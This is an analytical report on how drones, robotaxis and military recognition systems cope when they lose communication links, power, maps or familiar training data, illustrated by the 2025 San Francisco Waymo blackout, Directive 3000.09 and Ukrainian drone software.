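In practice, repeating messages makes mistakes rare. If each message has a 90% chance of arriving, three independent attempts raise the chance that at least one arrives to 99.9%. But a jammer can block all three, which makes jamming a common-cause failure. Larger groups also need more messages. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and if each pair has an independent 90% chance of exchanging a message, the chance that all 21 succeed is 0.9²¹, or about 11%.

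Designers can reduce the need for messages by assigning each drone a building before departure, as in the survey missions described earlier, although no other drone then covers for one that fails. If four drones instead choose independently and at random among four buildings, they will inspect about 2.7 of them on average, or 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴).

Drones can also watch each other. Bondar suggests that V2Us may do this by recognising markings painted on each other's wings. Six or seven reportedly fly at different heights to keep one another in view, and when air defences bring one down, the rest take evasive action and regroup. She stresses that the explanation is an inference from images and observed behaviour. If it is right, cloud or darkness could break up the group even though jamming could not.

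There is little field evidence for this kind of coordination. In 2025, CSIS found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine and no true swarms, meaning groups whose members communicate, decide and adapt together. A Russian company, Kronshtadt, had been promoting a system since 2021 in which up to ten small drones would reassign tasks among themselves in flight. By April 2026, Bondar had found no verifiable evidence that anyone had used it in combat. Russia readily tests unfinished weapons in Ukraine, so she thinks the system never got past the concept stage.

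In the largest combined operation in these accounts, Ukrainian operators remotely controlled dozens of ground robots and drones in an attack on Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024. The machines cleared mines and fired machine guns without any infantry. The attack showed that people can coordinate many machines while their links work, but it did not show what the machines would have done if they had lost contact.

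### Losing the person who would catch an error

Besides steering, an operator watching the video can notice that the software has picked the wrong object and call off the task. The importance of this check depends on how rare the right object is.

Suppose an area contains 10 military vehicles and 190 civilian ones. Software that detects 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for military will flag 9.5 of each on average. Half of the vehicles it flags are therefore civilian, even though it classifies 95% of all vehicles correctly. An operator who reviews every detection, approves the real targets and rejects 90% of the false ones reduces the number of civilian vehicles targeted from 9.5 to about one, but can't do this once the machine loses contact.

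Terminal guidance keeps part of this protection because the pilot looks at the target before marking it, but the scene may change afterwards. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 20 metres a second takes another 50 seconds to arrive, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. A pilot who still has a link may be able to adjust the flight path. With the V2U, any human check comes before launch.

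The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to plan for degraded or lost communications. If that happens, the weapon must not select and engage a target, or a specific group of targets, that an authorised human operator had not already selected. This wording appears to predate the directive's 2023 revision.

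Terminal guidance can meet this rule, because the drone continues towards a target that a person chose. A drone that loses both its link and its target and then searches for a new target would break it. A simple tracker that switches to another vehicle by mistake is harder to classify, because it attacks something nobody approved even though its designers never meant it to select a new target.

The rule covers semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit such weapons, and that people expect them to be useful where communications fail. Operating without a link would therefore not by itself put a drone like the V2U outside American policy.

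Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the latest published version took effect on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version keeps the old definition of an autonomous weapon, except that it drops the word "human" before "operator", and that it defines an operator as a person. The new version still lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. This suggests that the rule on lost links survived, but its exact wording may have changed.

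A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force, though the Pentagon may have revised it without announcing the change.

The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons is under dispute. Tan (2026) calls for an update rather than an overhaul in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover both drones and the software that selects targets and directs many drones at once. A drone that loses contact with such software can no longer receive an order to stop from it.

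## What happens when power, mobile networks, maps and cloud services fail?

A robotaxi can usually cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed, but a fleet can still get stuck because hundreds of cars may need the same few people, phone masts or tow trucks at once. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars stood still for more than two minutes nearly 1,600 times.

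A vehicle cut off from outside services can run its driving software as long as it has electricity. Its battery probably lasts about a day in normal service. Its map stays useful until the roads change, and an earthquake could change many roads at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, and traffic lights went dark. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. The first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to spend time moving it so more crews could get in.

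Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days, and so many did this at once that a backlog built up. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early stages, but that requests overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

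*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state's utilities regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, about two per car. The cars eventually drove on after 96% of these stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

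One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA says this is an undercount because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also says the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the blackout. The agency was using the case to ask for stricter planning rules, so it had a reason to stress the harm.

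Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the fire crew set out. The company told the hearing that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations and that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., so suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets.

### Too few staff or no signal?

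Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many requests at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars ran into trouble. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed.

Axios reported at the time that other specialists suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considers that possibility and two others: the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting requests and assigning them to staff. He also noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

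Waymo blames the backlog on a surge in requests and does not mention lost connections. The long waits on its hotline, which it attributes to the same surge, fit this explanation. But a weak mobile signal could have made the backlog worse by making each request take longer.

A month earlier, Waymo had announced that its remote assistance programme had passed an outside audit, according to The Tech Portal's *Waymo resumes service after citywide power outage causes suspensions in SF* (2025). The auditors compared the programme with industry practice, which is a much easier test than handling a surge of requests from a whole city.

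### How a backlog forms

An example with invented figures shows why a system that copes easily on a normal day can fail so badly. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute.

On a normal day, each car sends one request every two hours. The fleet therefore sends 1,000 ÷ 120, or about 8.3 requests a minute, and each one occupies an assistant for half a minute:

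assistants busy = 8.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4

Sixteen assistants are free, so a car hardly ever waits.

During a blackout, each car sends a request after every five minutes of driving. If answers came instantly, the fleet would send 200 requests a minute, five times what the assistants can handle. The line grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 40 requests a minute. From then on, each car gets an answer once every 25 minutes:

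time between answers = 1,000 cars ÷ 40 answers a minute = 25 minutes

Of those 25 minutes, the car drives for five and waits for 20, including the half-minute an assistant takes to handle its request. At any moment about 800 cars are stationary, although none of them has a fault.

The same calculation shows how much various changes would help or hurt.

| Change to the example | Time between answers | Wait |
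|---|---|---|
| None | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 12.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Half the cars off the road | 12.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Half as many requests per minute of driving | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Poor connection, so each request takes 60 seconds | 50 minutes | 45 minutes |

Halving the requests helps little because the assistants are still overloaded. The backlog disappears only when requests fall by about 80%, so that each car can drive for almost 25 minutes between them. Taking cars off the road early helps more, which supports Koopman's point about suspending the service.

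The example's ratio of one assistant for every 50 cars is close to the one for every 43 that Waymo reported in February 2026. But Waymo's staff serve all its cities, so they may have had spare capacity elsewhere, and the company does not disclose how often cars send requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, puts the average time to resolve a robotaxi stall at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Her figure covers stalls of many kinds, so its match with the example is a coincidence.

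### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which should reduce requests. It also promised better emergency planning. It later told the hearing that it had trained more hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritise the most urgent problems. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

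The software change may not work in some blackouts, because the car presumably learns of each blackout over the mobile network, which may fail at the same time. A car could instead infer a blackout from several dark traffic signals in a row, which requires no connection.

California was already drafting new rules for autonomous vehicles, and approved them in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can send an electronic message closing an area to autonomous vehicles, and companies must direct their cars out of the area within two minutes of receiving it. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, and the state can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The emergency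 provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

These rules directly address the hotline failure. They do less about the backlog, since the state's summary mentions training and qualifications for remote staff but no minimum number of staff. An order to leave an area works only if it reaches the cars and they can still move.

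San Francisco wanted companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with city agencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Cummings made a similar proposal, with extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. Cummings also wants federal rules to require backup remote operations. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from the Bay Area, proposed a federal bill on hotlines and training for emergency crews.

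### Later fleet stalls

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu had over 1,000 cars in the city. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops.

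One passenger said he was trapped for nearly two hours on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. His video showed the car's help line repeatedly disconnecting his calls (City News Service, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

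So many cars stopping together suggests a shared cause. But "system failure" could mean a fault in the cars' software, the mobile network or Baidu's central computers, so the Wuhan stoppage is weak evidence that any particular one of them failed. A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

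Waymo cars stalled again in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, three days after California's emergency provisions took effect, this time with the power on. More than 30 got stuck in a parking area at a fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Waymo blamed heavy congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures. The president of the local firefighters' union told KQED that when the first car in a line of robotaxis gets confused, the cars behind it also stop and block the road. The mayor then asked the state to require companies to show that their cars can handle extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones.

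On 18 November 2026, central San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain, nearly as much as it normally gets in a month. At least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Remote staff needed half an hour to move one of them into the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) recounts that the company had already updated its software after a car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and then had to pause service in Atlanta when it happened again.

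When more storms approached the following week, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before they arrived, saying this would keep roads clear for emergency crews (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Stopping early avoids the delay of December 2025, when the company had to recover a fleet from streets that were already jammed. A taxi service can do this because its customers can stay at home or travel another way, but an operator that needs its vehicles for an evacuation or to deliver supplies could not. Stopping early also requires a forecast, which is not available for earthquakes.

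### When satellite internet goes down

Satellite internet lets an operator reach a vehicle where there are no phone masts, but it can fail everywhere at once. In August 2025 a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting during a test off California. The test stopped for almost an hour, according to internal documents described in *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story published by Marine Link.

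Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so losing a few should make little difference. Having so many satellites does not protect against a common-cause failure that affects the whole network.

In April 2025, Starlink was working but struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at the same time, although the Navy also blamed radios and a network system from other suppliers in its report. Starlink's owner can also cut off the service. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had done this to Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory.

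Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thinks the benefits of a cheap service available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That seems reasonable if the boats can do something useful during an outage. A boat could carry on for an hour without new instructions if it had a stored route and a rule for what to do without contact. Reuters does not say which instructions the Navy's boats held on board. A second satellite network would also help if it did not share ground stations, software or a supplier with the first.

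### What a vehicle can carry with it

Some of these outside services have a substitute that fits on the vehicle, but each substitute runs out in a different way.

| Service | Substitute on board | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Map updates | A stored street map | Until the road changes |
| Cloud computing | Driving software, the current trip, rules for lost contact | Software: while there is power. Trip: until it ends |
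| Charging | The battery | Roughly a day of service |
| Repair | Backup computers and overlapping sensors | Until the backup fails too |

#### Maps

Waymo loads its street maps onto the cars in advance, Jacobs explains in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. A stored map goes out of date only when roads change. Suppose a trip covers 20 stretches of road and each has a 0.1% chance of changing on any day. After 30 days without updates, the chance that the whole route still matches the map is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. These figures are invented, and they assume that changes happen independently. An earthquake breaks that assumption because it can alter hundreds of streets in a minute, so even a map updated the day before may be wrong.

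In a flood, the buildings and signs above the water still match the map, so the car can locate itself, but the map doesn't show how deep the water is or whether the road underneath has washed away.

The best-documented case of driverless cars encountering a changed road involves ordinary construction work. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state then banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing repeated incidents of this kind. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) notes that the company had recalled more than 3,800 cars in June over a similar problem. It is unclear whether the cause was an outdated map,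 poor recognition of the roadworks or a bad decision. These cars were in a wealthy region with working phone networks and regular map updates, whereas disaster areas change faster and have less phone coverage and fewer map updates.

#### Cloud computing

A robotaxi's driving computers are on board, so losing the cloud does not by itself stop it from steering or braking. But the company can no longer send it new trips, map changes, road closures or advice. After finishing its current trip, the car needs a stored rule about where to go. How well that rule works depends on what whoever wrote it anticipated. "Return to the depot" is sensible in a normal network failure, but after an earthquake it could send hundreds of cars across an evacuation route. San Francisco's filing asks companies to plan for this, because gas leaks and broken roads could force people to leave quickly.

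#### Charging

In February 2026 Waymo's 3,000 cars were driving more than four million miles a week. That is about 190 miles per car per day, close to the full range of many electric cars. If a power failure shut down the chargers, most of the fleet would probably have to stop within about a day, and cars that were already due to charge would stop sooner.

A stationary car also uses energy, because its computers, sensors and heating or cooling stay on. If they draw 2.5 kilowatts, a car with 20 kilowatt-hours left lasts eight hours and one with 5 kilowatt-hours lasts two. At the July fireworks, some cars ran out of charge while idling in traffic, and crews had to tow them, according to The Next Web (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) says the incident affected about a dozen cars, fewer than KQED counted in the parking area. A car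 that needs only a few seconds of remote advice can therefore end up needing a tow if it waits too long for assistance.

An operator can keep its fleet running longer during a power outage by having generators or large batteries at its depots, or by taking most cars out of service early to save their charge. Either measure has to be in place before the power fails.

#### Repair and spare parts

Backup parts on a robotaxi, such as Waymo's second computer, mainly give it time to stop safely. Somebody must then repair the car before it carries passengers again. Even small jobs can require a person. Gioino reports that Waymo's cars cannot close their own doors and that the company has paid DoorDash delivery workers to close them. Those workers, like tow trucks and mechanics, must use the same roads as everyone else.

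There is little public evidence on how long robotaxi fleets could run without deliveries of spare parts. For example, an operator that replaces two sensors a week and keeps 20 in stock would have enough for ten weeks. If rubble, mud and minor collisions made sensors fail ten times as often, the same stock would last one week.

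## How well do systems cope with scarce and unfamiliar data?

Systems can cope with little data when engineers start from a model that already recognises similar objects and collect fresh examples where the system will operate. Performance can fall sharply when the surroundings change and nobody retrains the model. In 2024, the Pentagon's image-recognition software reportedly identified a tank about 60% of the time, but only 30% in snow. The public evidence for newer remedies, such as generated images and deliberately crude simulations, consists mostly of plans and demonstrations.

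A "lack of data" can mean three things. A navy may have too few images of sea mines. A drone maker may have plenty of images, but they were taken in deserts and its customers fight in forests. An army may have images that were suitable last month but are now out of date because the enemy has changed how its vehicles look. More images of the same kind would help the navy but do little for the drone maker or the army.

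### Too few examples

Finland's navy hunts mines in the Baltic with sonar, and its operators examine the images by eye. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, describes an attempt to automate part of this work. The navy supplied 1,299 images of mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks, although the dissertation elsewhere gives the number as "only hundreds". Vasankari and his colleagues added altered copies of the images to the training set and started with image-recognition models that other researchers had trained.

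No single model did well, so the team combined several:

y = g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + g₃y₃

Each y on the right is one model's estimate of the probability that the object is, say, a mine. Each g is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Another small network sets the weights for each image, so it can give more weight to models that tend to be right about similar images. The best combination identified 73.29% of objects correctly when the team counted mines and mine-like objects as one class. It beat every individual model, but Vasankari judged it too unreliable for operations. Overall accuracy also treats mistaking a mine for a rock, the only one of the two errors that can sink a ship, the same as mistaking a rock for a mine.

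Having few images makes testing harder as well as training. The team held back a different tenth of the images for testing in each of ten rounds. If the images were independent of each other, chance could move a result of 73% by about 2.4 percentage points in either direction. With a single test on 130 images, the margin would be almost eight points, enough for a worse model to score higher than a better one.

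The images were also poor. The system that produced them had already processed the sonar data, which reduced the resolution, and they recorded only roughly where each object lay. Collecting more images in the same way would not restore the lost detail. Vasankari argues that armed forces produce a great deal of useful data and then waste it, because their systems don't save what operators notice in a form engineers can use later. If he is right, some of the scarcity comes from poor record-keeping and would be fairly cheap to fix.

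### Examples from the wrong place

The drone maker's problem is distribution shift. The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on the harm such a mismatch can do when a model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows a tank:

e_new ≤ e_old + d + λ

Here e_new is the model's error rate in the new setting and e_old is its error rate in the old one. The term d measures how different the settings are. Two models that the training method could have produced may disagree with each other at different rates on the old and new images, and d is the largest gap between those two rates for any such pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that a single model can achieve.

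The proof takes three steps. Call the best single model B.

1. In the new setting, the trained model can be wrong only where it disagrees with B or where B is wrong too. Its error is therefore at most its rate of disagreement with B plus B's own error there.
2. By the definition of d, the two models disagree in the new setting at most d more often than in the old one.
3. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two error rates combined.

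Adding these up gives the trained model's old error, d, and B's errors in both settings, which together are λ.

If a model's old error is 5%, d is 30% and λ is 4%, the bound is 39%. The real error in the new place could be 39% or could still be 5%, since the formula gives only an upper limit. If d is instead 80% and λ is 20%, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. A low error in the old place therefore guarantees little about the error in the new one. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled images of the new place, but calculating λ requires labelled images, which they usually lack.

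It does help show which remedy might work. If a forest merely looks different from a desert, d is large and λ may be small, so a model trained on both could do well. But a tank under deep snow may look just like a snow-covered rock to a camera. In that case no model that relies only on the camera can be reliably right, so λ is large, and the army needs another sensor more than additional pictures.

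Ukrainian forces quickly lost American drones over the forests of Kharkiv, which could reflect distribution shift, satellite jamming or both. CSIS says the drones had recently been tested in the United States, and it contrasts war zones with safe test sites such as those in Arizona. But it names no models and gives no numbers. Jamming matters here because a drone that can't determine its position can be lost even if it recognises every vehicle below it. Flying the same drones over the same forest without jamming would help to separate the causes.

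Engineers can sometimes extend a system to unfamiliar views. Skydio's drones could at first use cameras to navigate only below 30 metres, because too few distinct features on the ground were visible from higher up. According to CSIS, the company raised the limit to 300 metres with better geometric methods and a large amount of its own flight data. This account comes from an interview with the manufacturer, and a company without as much flight data could not easily repeat the improvement.

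The figures on tanks in snow concern Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses software to find objects in satellite and drone images. Nordot, a news platform, relays them from Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with closer to 60% for Maven. Maven's figure for snow would be more useful with the soldiers' score in snow for comparison, since snow hides tanks from people too. The figures are also for the software as it was in 2024, and developers have had two years to improve it.

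Looking again may not solve the problem, because the same snow covers the tank in every image. Three looks would find a tank about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) if each had an independent 30% chance of success, but the real gain is probably much smaller.

### When the objects look the same but become rarer

A model can also become less useful in a new place because the objects it looks for are rarer there, even if every object looks exactly as it did in training. The table shows how a hypothetical detector that finds 95% of the vehicles of interest and wrongly flags 2% of everything else would perform on 10,000 objects. In the first case, one in five objects is a vehicle of interest, as might happen near a military base. In the second, one in 500 is, as on an ordinary road.

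| | One in five | One in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects of interest | 2,000 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 1,900 | 19 |
| False alarms | 160 | About 200 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 92% | About 9% |
| Share of all objects misclassified | 2.6% | 2.0% |

On the ordinary road, more than nine in ten alarms are false, but the overall error rate is slightly lower than near the base. A developer who measured only the overall error, which is also what the Ben-David bound covers, would conclude that the detector had improved. To make 92% of alarms correct on the road, the developer would have to cut the share of other objects that trigger false alarms from 2% to about 0.016%, a reduction by a factor of 125.

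This makes many published accuracy figures hard to use. CSIS puts the false-positive rate of Zvook, the Ukrainian network of listening stations, at 1.6%. If that means 1.6% of its alarms are false, the system is very good. If it means 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alarm, most alarms on a quiet night would come from cars and birds. The first meaning seems more likely, because Ukrainian forces keep many radars switched off until Zvook reports something.

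### Examples that go out of date

Ukrainian drone operators told CSIS that either side often needs less than a week to find a way to trick an AI model. The trick may be a new disguise, such as the tyres on tanks described earlier. How much this matters depends on how quickly the developers respond. If a model works for a days before the enemy finds a trick, and engineers need r days to restore it, then:

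share of time the model works = a ÷ (a + r)

If the enemy takes seven days to defeat each new version, a model that takes a month to retrain works about 19% of the time, one that takes a week works half the time, and one that takes a day works 88% of the time. The formula is too pessimistic in that a disguise seldom defeats a model completely and the enemy has to apply it to many vehicles, but too optimistic in that an enemy who has beaten several versions may beat the next one faster.

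Only the ratio of a to r matters, so doubling the time the enemy needs helps as much as halving the retraining time. Ukrainian companies therefore encrypt the software on their drones. CSIS says the Russians can copy captured hardware within weeks, but encryption makes it much harder to work out how the software operates.

A retrained model may also become worse at something it used to do well. Ukraine's Avengers team, which develops recognition software for the defence ministry, keeps a separate set of test images that it never uses for training. For a particular tank, the set includes different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. The team can use these images to check whether a new version still recognises the tank under familiar disguises, but not whether it would recognise the tank under a new one.

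### Retraining public models on local images

Retraining works with few images because a model trained on many ordinary pictures can already detect edges, textures and shapes. Engineers only have to adjust it to label certain combinations of these features as "armoured vehicle".

Ukrainian developers often choose new images to match the intended sector of the front, type of drone and even type of camera, Bondar, of CSIS, explains in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. Around Bakhmut, for example, both armies had dug in, while elsewhere small Russian squads were crossing open ground. Reconnaissance drones high above film troops from a different angle than attack drones close to the ground, so images from one type may be of little use to the other.

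Volunteers label much of the material according to government standards. Companies then choose suitable images from the military's collection and train their models on government computers. They take away the finished models but not the images. This gives a small company access to far more data than it could gather itself.

Not every company uses the military's collection. ZIR, one of the companies in the CSIS report, trained its software on publicly available data and says its drones can lock on to a target from a kilometre away. Vasankari spent ten days in the Kyiv region in July 2025 and found that every company he met that was developing automatic tracking used YOLO, a family of fast, public object-detection models, or something similar. Only a few said they concentrated on collecting data from the field. Pilots' stations could record video, but he heard that nobody made coordinated use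 of it afterwards. Vasankari calls his analysis largely speculative because the companies were reluctant to discuss the subject. He describes less organised use of data than CSIS does, perhaps because he met start-ups and CSIS studied the ministry's programme.

The clearest measured gain is in the range at which drones recognise targets. According to CSIS, it has grown from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in ideal conditions. The extra distance helps against portable jammers. CSIS doesn't separate the effect of retraining from that of better cameras and chips.

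Breaking Defense links local training to a three- or fourfold increase in successful strikes. That figure has the weaknesses described earlier. It also compares drones that steer themselves to the target with drones that people steer all the way, so it can't show how much the local images contributed. To measure that, crews would have to fly the same drone with the public model and with the retrained one.

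### Generated images

When real images are scarce, engineers can generate artificial ones. Carnegie Mellon University describes a 2026 project for vehicles made by Oshkosh, an American truck manufacturer. Sensor data from bad conditions is limited and expensive to collect, and public driving datasets contain mostly ordinary scenes. The researchers therefore use a world model, software that has learned to generate realistic scenes, to produce sensor data for rain, snow, fires and dust storms. They report robust performance in bad weather but give no figures comparing this method with training on real data.

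In terms of the Ben-David bound, generated images help if they resemble the new setting more closely than the old images do. A generator trained on many images of snow and trucks can probably produce a convincing truck in snow, but it has no basis for producing an accurate sonar image of an unfamiliar type of mine. If the dust in generated images is unrealistic, a model trained on them may learn to recognise trucks in that dust and still fail in real dust.

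Generated images are even less reliable for testing. Vasankari notes that his 73% accuracy is lower than that reported in studies that used cleaner or synthetic sonar data. The methods also differ, so the use of real images may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason to check whether the test images behind any high score were recorded by a sensor or generated by a computer.

### Many crude simulations instead of one good one

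Engineers who train robots in simulation have usually tried to make the simulation as realistic as possible. DARPA's TIAMAT programme (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies) is testing whether many varied, simple simulations and a few realistic ones prepare a robot better for places nobody has modelled. Alvaro Velasquez, the programme's manager, told Army Technology, a trade publication, that a highly detailed simulation makes the software "overfit", meaning that it learns peculiarities of the simulation that do not hold elsewhere.

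For example, a robot moving at 10 metres a second on dry ground, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, needs about 6.4 metres to stop. If it practises only in a perfect copy of that ground, it may learn to brake seven metres from an obstacle. In mud, where the coefficient might be 0.3, it needs about 17 metres and hits the obstacle. A robot that practises in crude copies of many surfaces, from ice to concrete, has to learn either to judge the grip or to brake early everywhere, and braking early makes it slower on dry ground.

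Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *From Abstraction to Reality*, explain the programme's reasoning in more detail. Places that look different often share what they call semantic anchors, ideas that stay the same from one place to another. Doors vary in appearance, but all give access. SRI, one of the research teams, applies this to objects in general. Its article *Teaching machines to learn like humans could help autonomous systems* explains that software trained on thousands of pictures of chairs may miss one with three legs, whereas software that identifies chairs as things to sit on could also accept a pile of rocks. SRI hopes this will help a robot in a bombed building, where doors and shelter no longer look as they did in training.

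Noorani and colleagues cite some earlier support for the idea, robot navigation research from 2023 in which less realistic simulation led to better results in the real world. Their paper contains plans and measures of success for TIAMAT itself, but no results. The first phase of the main contest takes place only in simulation. Each team's software has an hour to explore indoor and outdoor scenes it has never encountered, and then receives a new task. In the second phase, a four-legged robot performs in a real place that the organisers keep secret beforehand, after eight hours of practice on the terrain. Each phase lasts 18 months, according to Army Technology.

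Eight hours is short compared with the months that training in simulation can take, and it would fit within the US Air Force's 24-hour mission planning cycle. A rescue team at a collapsed building might have less than eight hours. The contest varies scenery, terrain and tasks, but the published plan does not include an opponent who tries to fool the robot. SRI names such opponents as a reason for its work, and another team plans to train against attacks.

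Vasankari's simulation work led him to a different conclusion, that a shortage of realistic simulators makes it difficult to move learned tactics into real use. In a study run entirely in simulation, he and a colleague trained two sides of three warships each to fight on a simplified map of the Baltic. With one learning method, the blue side won 33.9% of the battles, the red side won 11.7%, and the rest were draws. That method produced simple, aggressive tactics and generalised poorly. A second method produced more cautious tactics that resembled established naval practice.

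Both positions may be right, but for different tasks. Gravity and friction work the same way everywhere, so a robot can learn a lot about walking from crude simulations that vary them. Naval tactics depend on what the enemy will do, which a system cannot learn from varied terrain.

### Learning on the device

Some companies want machines to keep learning after they leave the factory. Scaleout, a Swedish company founded by Uppsala University researchers to bring machine learning to civilian trucks, now applies the same technology to drones. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, warns in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) that models without updates may lose relevance just when people need them most. Hellander has a commercial interest in selling updates, and he also teaches at the university, according to TechRadar.

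Scaleout uses federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and shares changes to the model instead of the images. In the standard method, a central computer averages the results, giving more weight to devices with more data:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Each w on the right is one of the model's internal numbers after a device has adjusted it, and each n is the number of images that device used. If two drones over a forest use 100 images each and produce values of 1.0 and 1.2, and a drone over a town uses 800 images and produces 2.0, the weighted average is 1.82, so the shared model suits the town much better than the forest. Vasankari lists such mismatches between devices among the method's weaknesses.

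Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a test in which Scaleout connected a computer at a Swedish air base and another in an Uppsala laboratory, then cut the laboratory's connection. The isolated computer kept detecting objects and selecting useful examples for learning at full speed. When the connection returned, it sent its stored alerts and model updates in order of priority. The test shows that the system can keep working alone, but not that the model became more accurate.

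A model that learns without human help also needs correct labels. If it mistakes a tank for a lorry and nobody corrects it, training on its own label will reinforce the mistake. An enemy could exploit this by showing it misleading objects. Having a person check new examples reduces the danger, but then the machine cannot fully learn until it regains contact.

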